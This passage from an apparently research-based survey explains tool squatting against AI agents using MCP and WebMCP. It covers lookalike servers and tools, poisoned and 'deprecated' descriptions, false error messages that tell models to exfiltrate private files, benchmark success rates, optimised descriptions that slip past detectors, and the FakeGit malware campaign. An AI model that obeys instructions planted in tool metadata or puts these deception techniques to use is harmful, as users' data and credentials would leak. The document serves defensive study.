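# Tool squatting in AI agent ecosystems, and the namespace and identity defences against it

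## What tool squatting is and how an agent comes to call a tool

Tool squatting is the deceptive registration or presentation of a tool so that an AI agent, or the person setting one up, uses it in place of the genuine one. An AI agent here is a language model that acts through other software. The model writes text, and a program around it turns some of that text into calls to tools, which might look up a customer record, search the web or send an email. The model normally sees only each tool's name and a short description, not its code, and the person who installed the tools often had little more to go on. An attacker who misleads either of them with a convincing name and description may therefore receive calls meant for the genuine tool.

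Tool squatting resembles older attacks on web addresses and software packages. Domain squatters register addresses similar to a company's and wait for people to mistype the real one. In package typosquatting, an attacker uploads a software library to a public index such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python) under a name one letter away from that of a popular library, and a programmer who mistypes the popular name installs the attacker's code. In both cases, registering a new name costs little or nothing, and the name alone does not prove who holds it.

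Suppose a company that owns the domain example.com runs an invoicing service and offers agents a server called "invoices" with one tool, `send_invoice`. An imitator buys examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and also offers a server called "invoices" with a tool called `send_invoice`. The two tools have identical descriptions and take the same inputs: a customer's email address, an amount, a due date and the bank account for payment.

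### From a catalogue entry to a call

Most published work on tool squatting concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets AI applications list and call tools offered by separate programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, and other large vendors have since adopted it. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it announced the protocol's July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though such counts usually include automated builds.

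The host application, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code, runs the model, gathers the tool lists and carries out the model's tool calls. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to a host. It may run at a web address or on the user's own machine.

The publisher first enters the server in a registry, a catalogue where others can find it. A person who wants to send invoices searches the registry, finds "invoices" and adds it to the host, usually by putting a few lines in a settings file. These lines give the command that starts a local server or the address of a remote one. In some set-ups, an agent finds and installs the server itself. The host then connects to the server and sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts.

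The host does this with every connected server and, according to the Model Context Protocol project's overview (2026), combines the responses into one list for the model. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and describe the host sending the model this list along with its standing instructions and the conversation so far. The model outputs a tool name and a set of arguments, but the host makes the call by sending a `tools/call` request to the relevant server. The host then adds the result to the model's context before the model generates more text.

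The call contains only the tool's name, the arguments, and metadata about the protocol version and the calling application. Nothing in it identifies the tool's publisher. Whether example.com or examp1e.com receives the request depends on which connection the host uses, and someone configured that connection in a settings file, perhaps months earlier.

Servers report names that their authors choose freely, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification warns that two servers may report the same name and that hosts should not rely on it to tell them apart. The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake described in older accounts of MCP, and it lets hosts keep a tool list for a set time without requesting it again. A standard tool definition still carries no proof of who wrote it.

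### Listing, installation, selection

Before an agent can call a tool to send an invoice, a person or software has to match a name to a particular program at three stages.

The first step is the registry listing, which has to lead to the right publisher's software. In the public registries of 2025, very little ensured that it did. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July of that year. Four of the registries (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) worked mainly as indexes, showing a name, a description and a link to software hosted elsewhere. For 99 percent of their 52,539 servers, the software was in a public GitHub repository. Anyone could submit an entry, so an imitator could list a second "invoices" with a plausible description and a link to the imitator's own repository, or choose a name close to a known one, such as Li and Gao's example of `github-mcp`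 for `github`.

Next, somebody installs the server. They can install the wrong one even if the registry is perfect, because people also take addresses from blog posts, search results and colleagues' messages. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a March 2025 survey by Hou and colleagues, called this danger server name collision, in which a malicious party registers a server under an identical or deceptively similar name to deceive users during installation. In the invoice case, one wrong digit in one line is enough to install the wrong server. The start command for a local server often uses npx, a utility that fetches a package from npm and runs it. Li and Gao point out that with the "latest" tag, npx fetches the newest version every time. The host then looks the name up again at each launch, when the user is no longer thinking about it.

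The model selects a tool during the conversation. The specification recommends unique tool names only within a single server. It gives the example of two servers that each offer a tool called `search`, and leaves the host to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix. An imitator doesn't need a lookalike name at this stage, because a second server can validly offer a tool with the exact name `send_invoice`. If both invoice servers are connected, the model receives two tools with the same name, description and inputs. Experiments have measured which of several such tools models pick, but even when the model picks correctly, the host may run the wrong one. In Li and Gao's 2025 tests, Cursor put the server's name in front of each tool's name when it sent the list to the model, but ignored that prefix when making the call. It ran whichever of two same-named tools came first in the list,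 which followed the order of the servers in the settings file.

*MCPSecBench* (2025), a security benchmark, and *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks and defences, both have separate entries for "package name squatting" on server names and on tool names. Server names matter when a server is listed and installed, and tool names matter when an agent selects a tool.

An imitator needs to succeed at only one stage. If the user has installed the examp1e.com server believing it to be the real one, the model's list contains only one `send_invoice`, so there is no conflict for the model or the host to detect. An attacker can also publish a useful currency converter under an honest name, wait for people to install it, and then offer a `send_invoice` tool on the same server. In that case the registry entry is accurate and the settings file is what the user intended, and the imitation exists only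 in the merged tool list. Checking publishers' names in the registry would not catch this second attack, and a host that separates same-named tools would not protect a user who installed the wrong server.

### The definition of April 2025

The term "tool squatting" was new in April 2025, when Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025) modelled it on domain squatting in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*. In their definition, a malicious actor inside a multi-agent system (a set of AI agents that work together) deceptively registers or presents a tool, capability or resource to mislead other agents or exploit how agents discover tools. They list three types of attack.

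*Registration squatting* means entering a fake tool or server in a registry. In one worked example, a rogue administrator registers a server named SecureCodeAnalyzerV2, advertises it as a vulnerability scanner and requests access to every code repository in the company. The administrator may also rewrite the access rules to allow or require all code-scanning agents to use it. The server then plants backdoors in the code it is supposed to check.

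*Description poisoning* is tampering with the description or other metadata of a tool that agents already use. For example, an insider edits the description of a company's own sales-data tool to add that the data is also copied to an external backup service, which the insider controls. An agent that reads this takes the copying for a normal feature and may send the data there itself, even though the tool's code has not changed.

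*MCP server spoofing* means running a server that impersonates a tool, so that agents connect to it and call it.

Narajala and colleagues wrote their list with large companies in mind. They assign registration squatting to an internal administrator and description poisoning to an internal agent, so only server spoofing can come from outside. As a remedy, they propose a registry that only administrators may write to. But a stranger who lists a second "invoices" in a public catalogue is registration squatting too, without being an administrator. The definition also covers only the deception of agents, although a person who pastes the wrong address into a settings file is a target as well, and probably an easier one. The altered sales-data tool differs from the other cases because it involves no impersonation. The tool is genuine but its description is false, which is closer to what most authors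 call tool poisoning.

The comparison with typosquatting holds very well for listing and installation, but less well for selection. *MCP-38* (2026), another taxonomy of threats, applies it to selection too and speaks of the "typosquatting of the agentic era". In one of its examples, the genuine tool is `create_support_ticket` and the impostor is `generate_support_incident`. Nobody would type one for the other, but a model asked to open a support ticket could choose either, because it goes by meaning as well as spelling. A defence that measures how many letters two names share would not flag the impostor. *MCP-38* attributes this problem to matchmaking logic in the protocol, which overstates the protocol's role, since MCP delivers the lists of tools but does not prescribe how a host uses its model. A host can remove the choice by showing the model only one of the two tools.

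### Poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

Three related attacks appear in the same papers, often under overlapping names. Much of the vocabulary comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The table applies each term to the invoice case, using Invariant Labs' definitions for the three related attacks.

| Term | What the attacker does | Which tool runs |
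|---|---|---|
| Tool squatting | Offers a second `send_invoice` and passes it off as example.com's | The imitator's |
| Tool poisoning | Hides instructions to the model in a tool's description, for example to read a private file and pass on its contents | The attacker's, along with any others the model calls as instructed |
| Tool shadowing | Writes into the description of an unrelated tool that invoices must carry a different bank account | The genuine `send_invoice`, with false arguments |
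| Rug pull | Gets approval for a harmless tool, then changes its definition or behaviour | The tool the user approved, in its changed form |

The term "tool poisoning" causes the most confusion. Most papers, including *MCP-DPT* and *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, follow Invariant Labs and use it for instructions hidden in a tool's description. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, uses it for a malicious actor deploying a tool that poses as a legitimate one. That is impersonation, and the paper's example is pure squatting. An attacker offers a second "SecureDocs Scanner", copies the description and input schema of the first, and claims the same vendor. The host may show both as duplicates, or merge them and keep the wrong one. The paper offers protection from tool squatting in its full title and from tool poisoning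 in its abstract, and two of its three authors had written the squatting paper two months earlier. Its claim that signatures thwart tool poisoning is therefore about forged origin. A signature does not remove hidden instructions that the signer put there. *MCPSecBench* uses the term in a third sense, for a malicious tool whose description the attacker has tuned to match the user's request.

"Shadowing" is also used in different ways. Invariant Labs, and Li and Gao, use it for an attack in which the description of the attacker's tool changes how the model uses someone else's tool, even if the attacker's tool never runs. The developer Willison (2025), relaying another writer's summary that same April, uses it for a malicious server that overrides or intercepts calls to a trusted one. *MCP-38* counts imitation of tool names as shadowing, and *SMCP* (2026), a proposal for a more secure version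 of the protocol, uses "cross-server shadowing" for overlapping definitions that lead an agent to the attacker's tool. These last three uses amount to squatting at the selection stage.

Attackers can combine these techniques. A squatter may add a line to the description urging the model to prefer this tool, or may behave well for a month and then change the code. The distinctions still matter because a check that catches one attack can miss another. Li and Gao built a scanner that looks for misleading descriptions, among other faults, and it flagged 18 servers, but such a scanner would find nothing misleading in a word-for-word copy of an honest description. Invariant Labs recommended pinning, which means storing a fingerprint of the approved version and refusing or flagging anything that differs. Pinning catches a changed definition, but if the user approved the fake examp1e.com server on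 the first day, the host will keep using it.

### What the imitator gains from one call

If the agent calls the imitator's `send_invoice` once, the imitator receives the arguments, which include the customer's email address, the amount, the due date and the company's bank details. The imitator also wrote the input schema, which can differ from the original's. For example, it could add a field for the customer's order history, which a model may well fill in if it has the information.

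A server may receive credentials with a tool call or before it. Remote servers can require an access token or an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to the service. For a local server, the key is often in the same settings entry as the start command, and the server receives it on launch. A user who pastes the real invoicing service's key into the fake server's entry therefore gives it away before the model has chosen a tool. The July 2026 version of MCP forbids hosts from reusing client credentials from one authorization server at another, which prevents some mix-ups but cannot protect a key that the user copied by hand. A fake local server is even worse, because it runs on the user's own machine and its code can do harm there without waiting for a tool call.

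The imitator also writes the tool's result, and the model has little else to go on when it reports back to the user. The fake tool can therefore confirm an invoice that it never sent. In Bhatt and colleagues' scenario, the false scanner sends the whole document to the attacker and may report that it found no personal data. With a stolen key, the imitator could also forward the request to the real example.com with a different bank account filled in. The customer would then get a genuine invoice from the real service, and the user might not notice a problem until the payment failed to arrive.

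Tool results can also contain instructions. Li and Gao made a tool fail on purpose and return an error about a missing parameter, worded to make the model fetch private data and call the tool again. When the attack targeted the host's built-in tools, such as its file reader, GPT-4o running in Cline complied in 40 percent of runs if the instruction was in the malicious tool's description and in all runs if it was in the error message. The error message was not always more effective. In Cursor, when the target was a tool on another server, the same model complied in 60 percent of runs with the description and in none with the error message. Each percentage comes from five runs, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Li and Gao present the tests only as evidence that the attack is feasible.

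The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any call and that the host show the inputs before sending them. The hosts that Li and Gao examined ask for confirmation by default, though an auto-run mode skips this step. But the user of the invoice tool would see `send_invoice` with the right customer and the right amount. They would have no reason to refuse unless the host also showed the address of the server about to receive the call and they noticed the digit in it.

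## Which tool a model picks when several fit the task

If a user has connected both invoice servers and the model chooses between the two `send_invoice` tools at random, the imitator receives half the calls. To get more than half, the imitator can change its tool's name, description or smaller fields that the model also reads. Researchers tested these changes in 2025 and 2026, both separately and together.

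The studies' attack success rates are not directly comparable. Some researchers counted an attack as successful once the model called the attacker's tool. Others also required the model to obey a harmful instruction that the tool sent back, so they counted a model as safe if it chose the wrong tool but ignored the instruction.

### A copy with almost the same name

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested a very simple imitation. They collected 304 working tools from public MCP servers and wrote 65 ordinary tasks for them, such as looking up a medical article by its catalogue number. To imitate a tool, they added "_v1" to its name and kept its description and inputs. An agent looking for the article then saw `get_pubmed_article_metadata` and `get_pubmed_article_metadata_v1` with identical descriptions.

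The copy could not do the task and always returned a false error message with instructions to do something else first, such as reading a phone number from a private file and writing it to a file the attacker chose. The researchers then inspected the test machine and counted a success only if the harmful act had taken place. The average success rate across ten models was 14.62 percent, the lowest of the benchmark's twelve attacks. Each model's rate is a multiple of 1.25 percent, which suggests 80 test cases per model.

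| Model | "_v1" copy: attack succeeded | "_v1" copy: user's task completed | False error with no genuine tool available: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.00% | 45.00% | 66.55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.50% | 13.75% | 17.05% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.25% | 57.50% | 27.21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.00% | 31.25% | 19.02% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.00% | 90.00% | 65.90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.00% | 80.00% | 64.92% |
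| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.75% | 93.75% | 85.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.50% | 41.25% | 19.02% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.25% | 27.50% | 25.86% |
| GPT-5 | 0.00% | 90.00% | 1.31% |

GPT-5 may have scored zero because it always chose the genuine tool, or because it called the copy and ignored the error message. It obeyed such messages in only 1.31 percent of cases even when the false tool was the only one available. Its completion rate is more informative because the copy did nothing useful, so an agent could complete the task only by calling the genuine tool. GPT-5 completed the task in 90 percent of cases, though it may have tried the copy first in some of them.

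DeepSeek-V3.1's results are easier to interpret because it usually follows the instructions in a false error. It did so in 85.25 percent of cases when it had no alternative tool, but the attack worked in only 13.75 percent when the genuine tool was also in the list. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that DeepSeek chose the copy about one time in six. The same calculation gives a little under a quarter for Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, and about half for Qwen3 8B. These estimates are rough, as the impossible result of 103 percent for Llama 3.1 70B shows, but for the stronger models they are well below the 50 percent expected from random choice.

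So the "_v1" suffix did little to attract these models. They may have avoided it because it suggests an older version, in which case "_v2" might have worked better. The genuine tool also comes first in the list in the example that Zhang and colleagues print, so a model that tends to pick the first suitable tool would choose it whatever the other tool was called.

They also tested a defence called MCIP, in which a small language model trained on examples of risky tool use checks the agent's activity and blocks what looks dangerous. It lowered the average success rate over all twelve attacks from 40.35 to 28.69 percent, but the share of tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 56.50 to 48.91 percent. Zhang and colleagues combine the two by multiplying the completion rate by the share of attacks that failed. On that measure the average improved only from 33.70 to 34.88 percent, and GPT-5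 did worse with the defence than without it. The published averages do not show how well MCIP worked against the "_v1" copies. In the invoice case, such a filter would have little reason to block a call to the imitator, since it looks like any other invoice request.

### A plausible name that copies nothing

An attacker's tool does not have to imitate a particular genuine one. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies WebMCP, a newer protocol that lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. Scripts on the page can register tools, and pages often load scripts from other companies, for example to show ads. The paper assumes that the attacker controls one of these scripts.

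The agents used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The four tasks were to save an article to a knowledge base, email a sales report, complete an online purchase and update a graphics driver, and each required three genuine tools in a fixed order. In most tests, the attacker added a tool that no task needed. Any call to it immediately sent data to the attacker's server, so these success rates measure the model's choice more directly than those for the "_v1" copies.

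| What the attacker registered | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Extra tool with a plausible business name | 55% | 50% | 12% | 39% | 83% |
| Description telling the model to call the tool before a genuine step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| A similar instruction inside a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
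| Description with a label such as "required" | 18% | 0% | 32% | 17% | 65% |
| Description presenting the tool as a prerequisite | 8% | 30% | 0% | 13% | 82% |
| Tool with the exact name of a genuine one, registered first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |

Lee and colleagues mention 40 runs for Claude with the long description, which would be ten per task. The other single-model rates are also consistent with 40 runs.

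The neutral tool was named `data_processor` and described only as processing and reformatting collected data. No model ever called it. A name that sounded like a normal office step, such as `report_formatter`, raised the average call rate to 39 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the name alone, which is doubtful because, by their own account, the description of `report_formatter` included a warning that reports might display incorrectly if nobody formatted them first. The models may have been responding to that warning.

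In a second experiment in the same paper, Lee and colleagues gave a tool the name `audit_logger` and changed its other fields one at a time within a single task. They write that this name produced significant success even with a neutral description, but they give no rate for that version, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter. In the closest version they report, they changed only the text explaining the tool's inputs. Gemini called this tool in every run, while GPT-5.4 and Claude never did.

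The altered input text probably didn't stop GPT-5.4 from calling the tool, because GPT-5.4 called it every time when the same text came with a manipulative description. The name `audit_logger` by itself therefore seems to have attracted no calls from GPT-5.4. Claude's zero calls are harder to interpret, because Claude called the tool in every run with the manipulative description alone but in none when the altered input text was added. How much a name alone affects a model's choice remains unknown, and for some models the effect may be close to zero.

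The name `report_formatter` was plausible, but this was not a name collision, because the agents had no genuine tool of that name to confuse with the attacker's. They called the genuine tools as well as the attacker's unnecessary one, so they usually finished the task and the user had little reason to suspect anything. An attacker could do the same to the invoicing service with a tool called `invoice_validator`, which no check for lookalike names would flag.

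The last row of the table shows a true collision. The attacker's script registered a tool under the real tool's name before the real tool could register, and the page kept whichever came first. All three models called the false tool in every run because the real one was missing from their list. The completion rate is low because the false tool used in the test stalled the task at its first step. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker who returned believable results would let the task continue, making the substitution harder to notice.

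### What the description adds

The WebMCP average rose to 59 percent when the description contained an instruction. The effect depended heavily on the wording and the model. Claude called the tool with the plausible name more often than the one with the instruction (50 versus 38 percent), and ignored both the long description and the "required" label. Gemini called the tool with the long description more often than any other in the table except the exact copy.

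Small changes in the set-up can matter just as much. A WebMCP tool can carry a declaration that it is read-only, meaning that it changes nothing. When Lee and colleagues added this declaration to `audit_logger` without changing its description, the three models called the tool in 87 percent of runs on average. In their wider test, which covered four tasks and used other names such as `report_auditor`, the read-only variant succeeded in 6 percent. A single percentage from these experiments is therefore not a reliable estimate for a different agent.

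*MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions that compete directly with a genuine tool. It used four existing tools, labelled Weather, Fetch, Search_servers and Use_tool, and ran each attack ten times. In one attack, the false tool's description claims that the original is deprecated, meaning its developers have retired it and users should switch. The agent acted on this claim in 100, 80, 90 and 80 percent of runs, respectively. In the other attack, the description claims that the false tool is the best option, and the rates were 70, 90, 80 and 50 percent.

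Guo and colleagues summarise these results as success rates of over 80 percent and above 70 percent. The averages (87.5 and 72.5 percent) support this, but the claims don't hold for every tool. With only ten runs, eight successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent, so the gap between the two claims could be partly luck. They also count results that match the malicious tool's intent as successes, not only cases where the model chose the wrong tool.

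The deprecation claim will probably still work better, because it rules out the other tool, whereas calling a tool "best" only gives the model a reason to prefer it. Honest developers also routinely publish deprecation notices when they replace an old version, so a host cannot simply reject every description that contains one. In the invoice case, the notice would be legitimate if it came from example.com, but the model cannot tell that examp1e.com wrote it.

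Guo and colleagues also report a 50 percent success rate, again from ten runs, for two tools with similar, ambiguous descriptions and no special claim. Random choice between two tools would give the same rate.

Zhang and colleagues also found an effect from praise. In one of their attacks, the copy's description opens by calling it the best tool in the world. With the same false error as before, the average success rate was 30.38 percent, about double the rate for the "_v1" copies. The promoted copies also had different names, so praise may not explain the whole difference. In the printed example, the copy is named `get_article_metadata`, which is shorter than the genuine name and has no suffix.

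In another version of this test, the promoted copy worked normally but had one extra input, the name of the model making the call. The attack succeeded if the model filled in that input, so there was no harmful instruction to refuse. GPT-5 did so in 86.25 percent of cases, so it called the promoted copy at least that often. The version with the false error had succeeded against GPT-5 in 1.25 percent of cases. A model can therefore have an attack success rate near zero on a security benchmark even if it picks the wrong tool most of the time, because it then declines to follow the tool's instructions. Declining would not protect the invoice user, since the imitator receives the customer's details with the call.

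GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. The attack succeeded in half of the cases with the promoted copy and the false error, but in only 5 percent when the promoted copy asked for the extra input. The model supplied that input in 95 percent of cases when it had no other tool, so it seems to have chosen the genuine tool because the copy asked for extra input. The average across all ten models was 42.50 percent.

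### Descriptions that look ordinary

Anyone who reads a tool's description can easily spot claims that it is the best tool, or orders to call one tool before another. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) asked whether an attacker could get the same effect with text that looks normal. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a genuine tool's description, guiding it towards versions that a stand-in agent selected and that read as fluent English. The finished descriptions typically resemble the original with mild praise added, of the kind that honest developers write about their own work.

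The attacker in this experiment never saw the victim's agent, its instructions or its tool list. Dai and colleagues optimised the attacker's tool descriptions against Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them on four models they had not used for optimisation. The agent usually saw ten tools, including one genuine tool for the task and one from the attacker. An attack succeeded if the model selected the attacker's tool instead of the genuine one; the model did not have to follow any further instruction. The tests used two sets of tools, one built by the researchers from real MCP servers and one from an existing benchmark called MetaTool.

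| Model | Tools from MCP servers | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (used for the optimisation) | 88.65% | 87.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 90.78% | 74.46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.43% | 78.01% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 75.18% | 75.18% |
| GPT-5 | 92.13% | 90.07% |

The highest rates are for GPT-5, which was not used to optimise the attack. Qwen3.8, the newest model in these experiments (August 2026), still chose the attacker's tool three times out of four.

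Dai and colleagues also tested cruder methods for comparison. One kept the genuine description and wrapped it in a tag marking it as important. Llama 3.3 70B chose that copy in 48.22 percent of cases with the MCP tools and 44.60 percent with MetaTool, close to the 50 percent expected from random choice between two equivalent tools. Rewriting the description as an advertisement gave similar rates (43.26 and 45.39 percent). Explicit commands to choose the tool reached 75.17 and 82.97 percent. The optimised descriptions contained no commands, yet the model chose them more often than the descriptions that did.

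The attack also usually succeeded against more than one genuine tool. Its success rate fell from 88.65 to 79.14 percent with two genuine tools and to 75.88 percent with three, where random choice among the four tools would give 25 percent. An attacker can also add more malicious tools, because one server may offer several. With three malicious tools against one genuine tool, the success rate rose to 95.03 percent.

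Detectors that scan descriptions for signs of an attack caught almost none of the optimised ones. Dai and colleagues ran five detectors, and the highest detection rate was 4.25 percent for the MCP tools and 6.36 percent for MetaTool. The rates suggest that each set had about 47 descriptions, so these rates would correspond to two and three descriptions. One detector, a language model instructed to look for manipulation, caught 85.3 percent of the descriptions with open commands and none of the optimised ones. A sixth detector, built to find hidden instructions, was useless because it flagged every genuine description as well. Tool descriptions explain what to do with a tool, so they all read somewhat like instructions.

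People did no better. Dai and colleagues asked 20 participants, recruited online, to rank sets of six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). Each set contained one genuine description and five from different attack methods. The genuine descriptions had an average rank of 4.03 and the optimised ones 4.00. Only the descriptions with tags or open commands ranked as significantly more suspicious than the genuine ones. With 20 people, the study could easily have missed a small difference. But the participants knew to look for something suspicious, and a user approving a tool call in the middle of other work is likely to look less closely.

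### Mistakes without an attacker, and the order of the list

Models also pick the wrong tool when nobody is trying to mislead them. Dai and colleagues gave each model one suitable tool among nine random others. GPT-5 chose correctly in 91.06 percent of cases with the MCP tools, and Llama 3.3 70B in 81.70 percent. On a third benchmark, MCP-Atlas, with tasks that need several tools in sequence, no model did better than 82.27 percent. Accuracy also fell as the list grew. With 20 tools it was 76.17 percent, with 30 it was 71.42, and with 40 it was 62.5. (The starting figure of 81.7 matches the score of Llama 3.3 70B, so this series probably describes that model.)

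An unrelated server might therefore occasionally receive an invoice by accident. These errors are too rare to explain the success of the optimised descriptions, but even an unskilled imitator would get some calls because of them.

The order of the tools may cause another kind of error. Language models often favour some positions over others when they answer multiple-choice questions, and choosing from a tool list is a similar problem. None of the success rates in these four studies separates the effect of a tool's position from that of its name and description. To measure the effect of position, researchers would have to test each pair of tools in both orders. If a model chose whichever tool was listed first both times, its choice would not depend on the text.

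Order can also determine the outcome in the software around the model, as it did on the WebMCP page and in Li and Gao's tests of Cursor. Prefixes that keep same-named tools apart are meant to fix this, but they do not affect which tool the model prefers.

### From the test bench to real use

Every one of these experiments begins with the attacker's tool already in the agent's list, and Dai and colleagues state that the attack cannot happen if nobody installs it. A 90 percent success rate therefore means nine out of ten relevant requests from users who have connected the attacker's server. The experiments don't measure how many users would connect it, and the number may be small. Dai and colleagues did list a harmless version of their server on a public MCP platform, and the agent always selected it in a simulated session with the host application Cline. This shows that a stranger can list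 such a server, but not that other people would install it. Some agents search for and install tools themselves, which removes the need for a user to do it.

The tool lists were also short. Dai and colleagues used between 5 and 20 tools in the attack tests, and the WebMCP tasks involved three genuine tools each. A developer with several servers connected may have far more. When the list grew from 10 to 20 tools, the success rate of the optimised descriptions fell from about 88 to 80 percent on Llama 3.3 70B. On GPT-5, it fell from 92.13 to 85.10 percent with the MCP tools and did not change with MetaTool. A longer list seems to make the attack somewhat harder, though it also makes it harder for a model to choose the right tool when there is no attack.

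The test agents were simpler than commercial ones. Dai and colleagues put the tool descriptions into a short prompt that told the model to choose one tool and reply in a fixed format. Lee and colleagues used a software substitute for Chrome's built-in WebMCP and ran the agent outside a normal browser. A commercial host adds its own long instructions and may ask the user before each call, and either could change the result.

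Such results may not repeat well. Before comparing their method with the advertising-style one, Dai and colleagues tried to reproduce its inventors' published results. For a tool that tells the time, the original success rate with a GPT model was 0 percent, but Dai and colleagues got 90 percent. For a search tool, the original rate was 100 percent and they got 60. They ran ten queries per tool, which they wrote themselves from the inventors' templates. Differences this large make it unwise to rely on any single small test, including the ten-run results of Guo and colleagues.

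Most of the models are no longer current, and the evidence that newer ones choose better is mixed. Lee and colleagues repeated part of their study with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the manipulative description, the attack's average success rate was 74 percent on these two older models and 59 percent on the three newer ones. The rate fell from 75 to 38 percent for Claude but rose slightly for the GPT models, from 72 to 78 percent. With the plausible business name, it fell from 75 to 55 percent for the GPT models and rose from 30 to 50 percent for Claude. The exact-name collision succeeded every time on all five models.

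Better models will probably learn to distrust explicit commands in a description, as Claude Opus 4.6 already does in part. It is less clear what they could learn from two honest-looking descriptions of the same service, since neither proves who runs the server. Lee and colleagues got their best results by changing the software around the model, not the model itself. They made the software reject a second tool with the same name from a different source, and restricted the data that tools from other companies could receive. The success rate fell to zero in all five attacks they tried this on. The models still called the attacker's tool in most of those runs, but no data reached the attacker.

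## The FakeGit campaign and agents that search for tools

Outside an experiment, an attacker first has to get somebody to install the tool. Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) described a campaign that attempted this through GitHub, where most developers of MCP servers publish their code. Island, which sells a web browser for businesses, calls the campaign FakeGit and counted about 7,600 malicious repositories from about 6,600 accounts.

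About 1,400 of the repositories involved AI tools, agents or workflows. More than 800 were disguised as MCP servers or agent skills, which are sets of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The AI-related part of the campaign grew in March and peaked in April, when the attackers created nearly 300 such repositories.

### A first case in February

The campaign spreads SmartLoader, a program that installs other malware. Researchers first found it in early 2024, and its operators used to target people looking for pirated software. The security company Trend Micro later found criminals using generative AI to write convincing repositories for it. By February 2026 the operators had moved on to MCP servers, according to Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

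The attackers targeted a server that lets a model read sleep and other health data from an Oura ring, a wearable sensor. An OpenAI engineer had published the genuine server 11 months earlier. According to Straiker, which sells security software for AI systems, one GitHub account made a harmless copy and four others copied that, which made the project seem to have a community. About a month later, a new account published a version with malware. It listed the other accounts as contributors and left out the engineer. The attackers then submitted this version to public catalogues, including MCP Market.

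The source code matched the original, so a user who read it would have found nothing wrong. The malware was in an extra file in the downloadable archive. Straiker treats the missing author as proof that one group ran all the accounts. Its other evidence is that the accounts were new and active at similar times, which is suspicious but does not establish who controlled each one.

### From a copied project to an infected computer

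One FakeGit repository imitated `awesome-claude-skills`, a collection of agent skills with more than 67,000 stars (similar to likes) and 7,600 forks (copies made by other users). The imitation used the same name under a different account, and its 63 stars and 18 forks were enough to make it look established at a glance.

The attackers also imitated developers. They copied the profile of a genuine GitHub user, Naveenkm07, to an account called Naveenkm007 and published a malicious MCP server there. The extra zero is easy to miss, like the digit in examp1e.com, and the copied profile gives a visitor even less reason to check the name.

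The final piece was the README, which GitHub shows on a repository's front page. One fake server supposedly connected agents to the data platform Databricks and offered 263 tools. Its download button fetched a ZIP archive, which the attackers told users to unpack and run. The archive contained a small launcher, a renamed interpreter for the programming language Lua, and a text file of about 300 kilobytes that was really a Lua program, deliberately made hard to read, but no MCP server.

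The launcher starts SmartLoader, which schedules itself to run again and looks up the address of the attackers' server on the Polygon blockchain, so the attackers can switch servers without changing the malware. SmartLoader then downloads encrypted components from GitHub and installs StealC, which steals browser passwords, cookies, active login sessions, and email and remote-access credentials.

The host received no tool definitions from the fake Databricks server, so the model had no tools to choose between. The attackers only needed a name and description that would persuade somebody to run a file. Island found that 62 percent of the fake skills and servers targeted companies or their developers, and about a third promised to work with a company's operational data. Genuine tools of this kind often need access to such data, but the malware didn't need to request access because it was already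 running on the user's computer.

### Listings on public catalogues

Island found more than 600 listings for the campaign's repositories on public catalogues, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. It could not determine whether the attackers submitted the repositories or the catalogues collected them automatically. Either is plausible for open indexes such as MCP.so and MCP Market.

Some catalogues also copied the README onto their own pages. Glama's page for a fake Gmail server described it as a tool for managing company email and reproduced the installation instructions, including the link to the malicious archive. A visitor could download the malware from there without seeing the repository or the account behind it. Someone who found the project on GitHub and then checked Glama would have seen the attackers' claims repeated on an apparently independent site.

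The listings probably made the copies more credible, as Island argues, but Island did not measure how many people or agents reached the copies through them. The 600 listings may also cover fewer than three quarters of the 800 fake skills and servers, because one repository can appear in several catalogues.

### What Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT recommended

An agent looking for a new tool reads the same catalogues and READMEs as a person. Island uses the term AgentBaiting for cases in which an agent finds a malicious repository during such a search, takes the README for honest documentation and passes the instructions on to the user. (A model can also suggest a name it remembers from its training data, which is a separate problem.)

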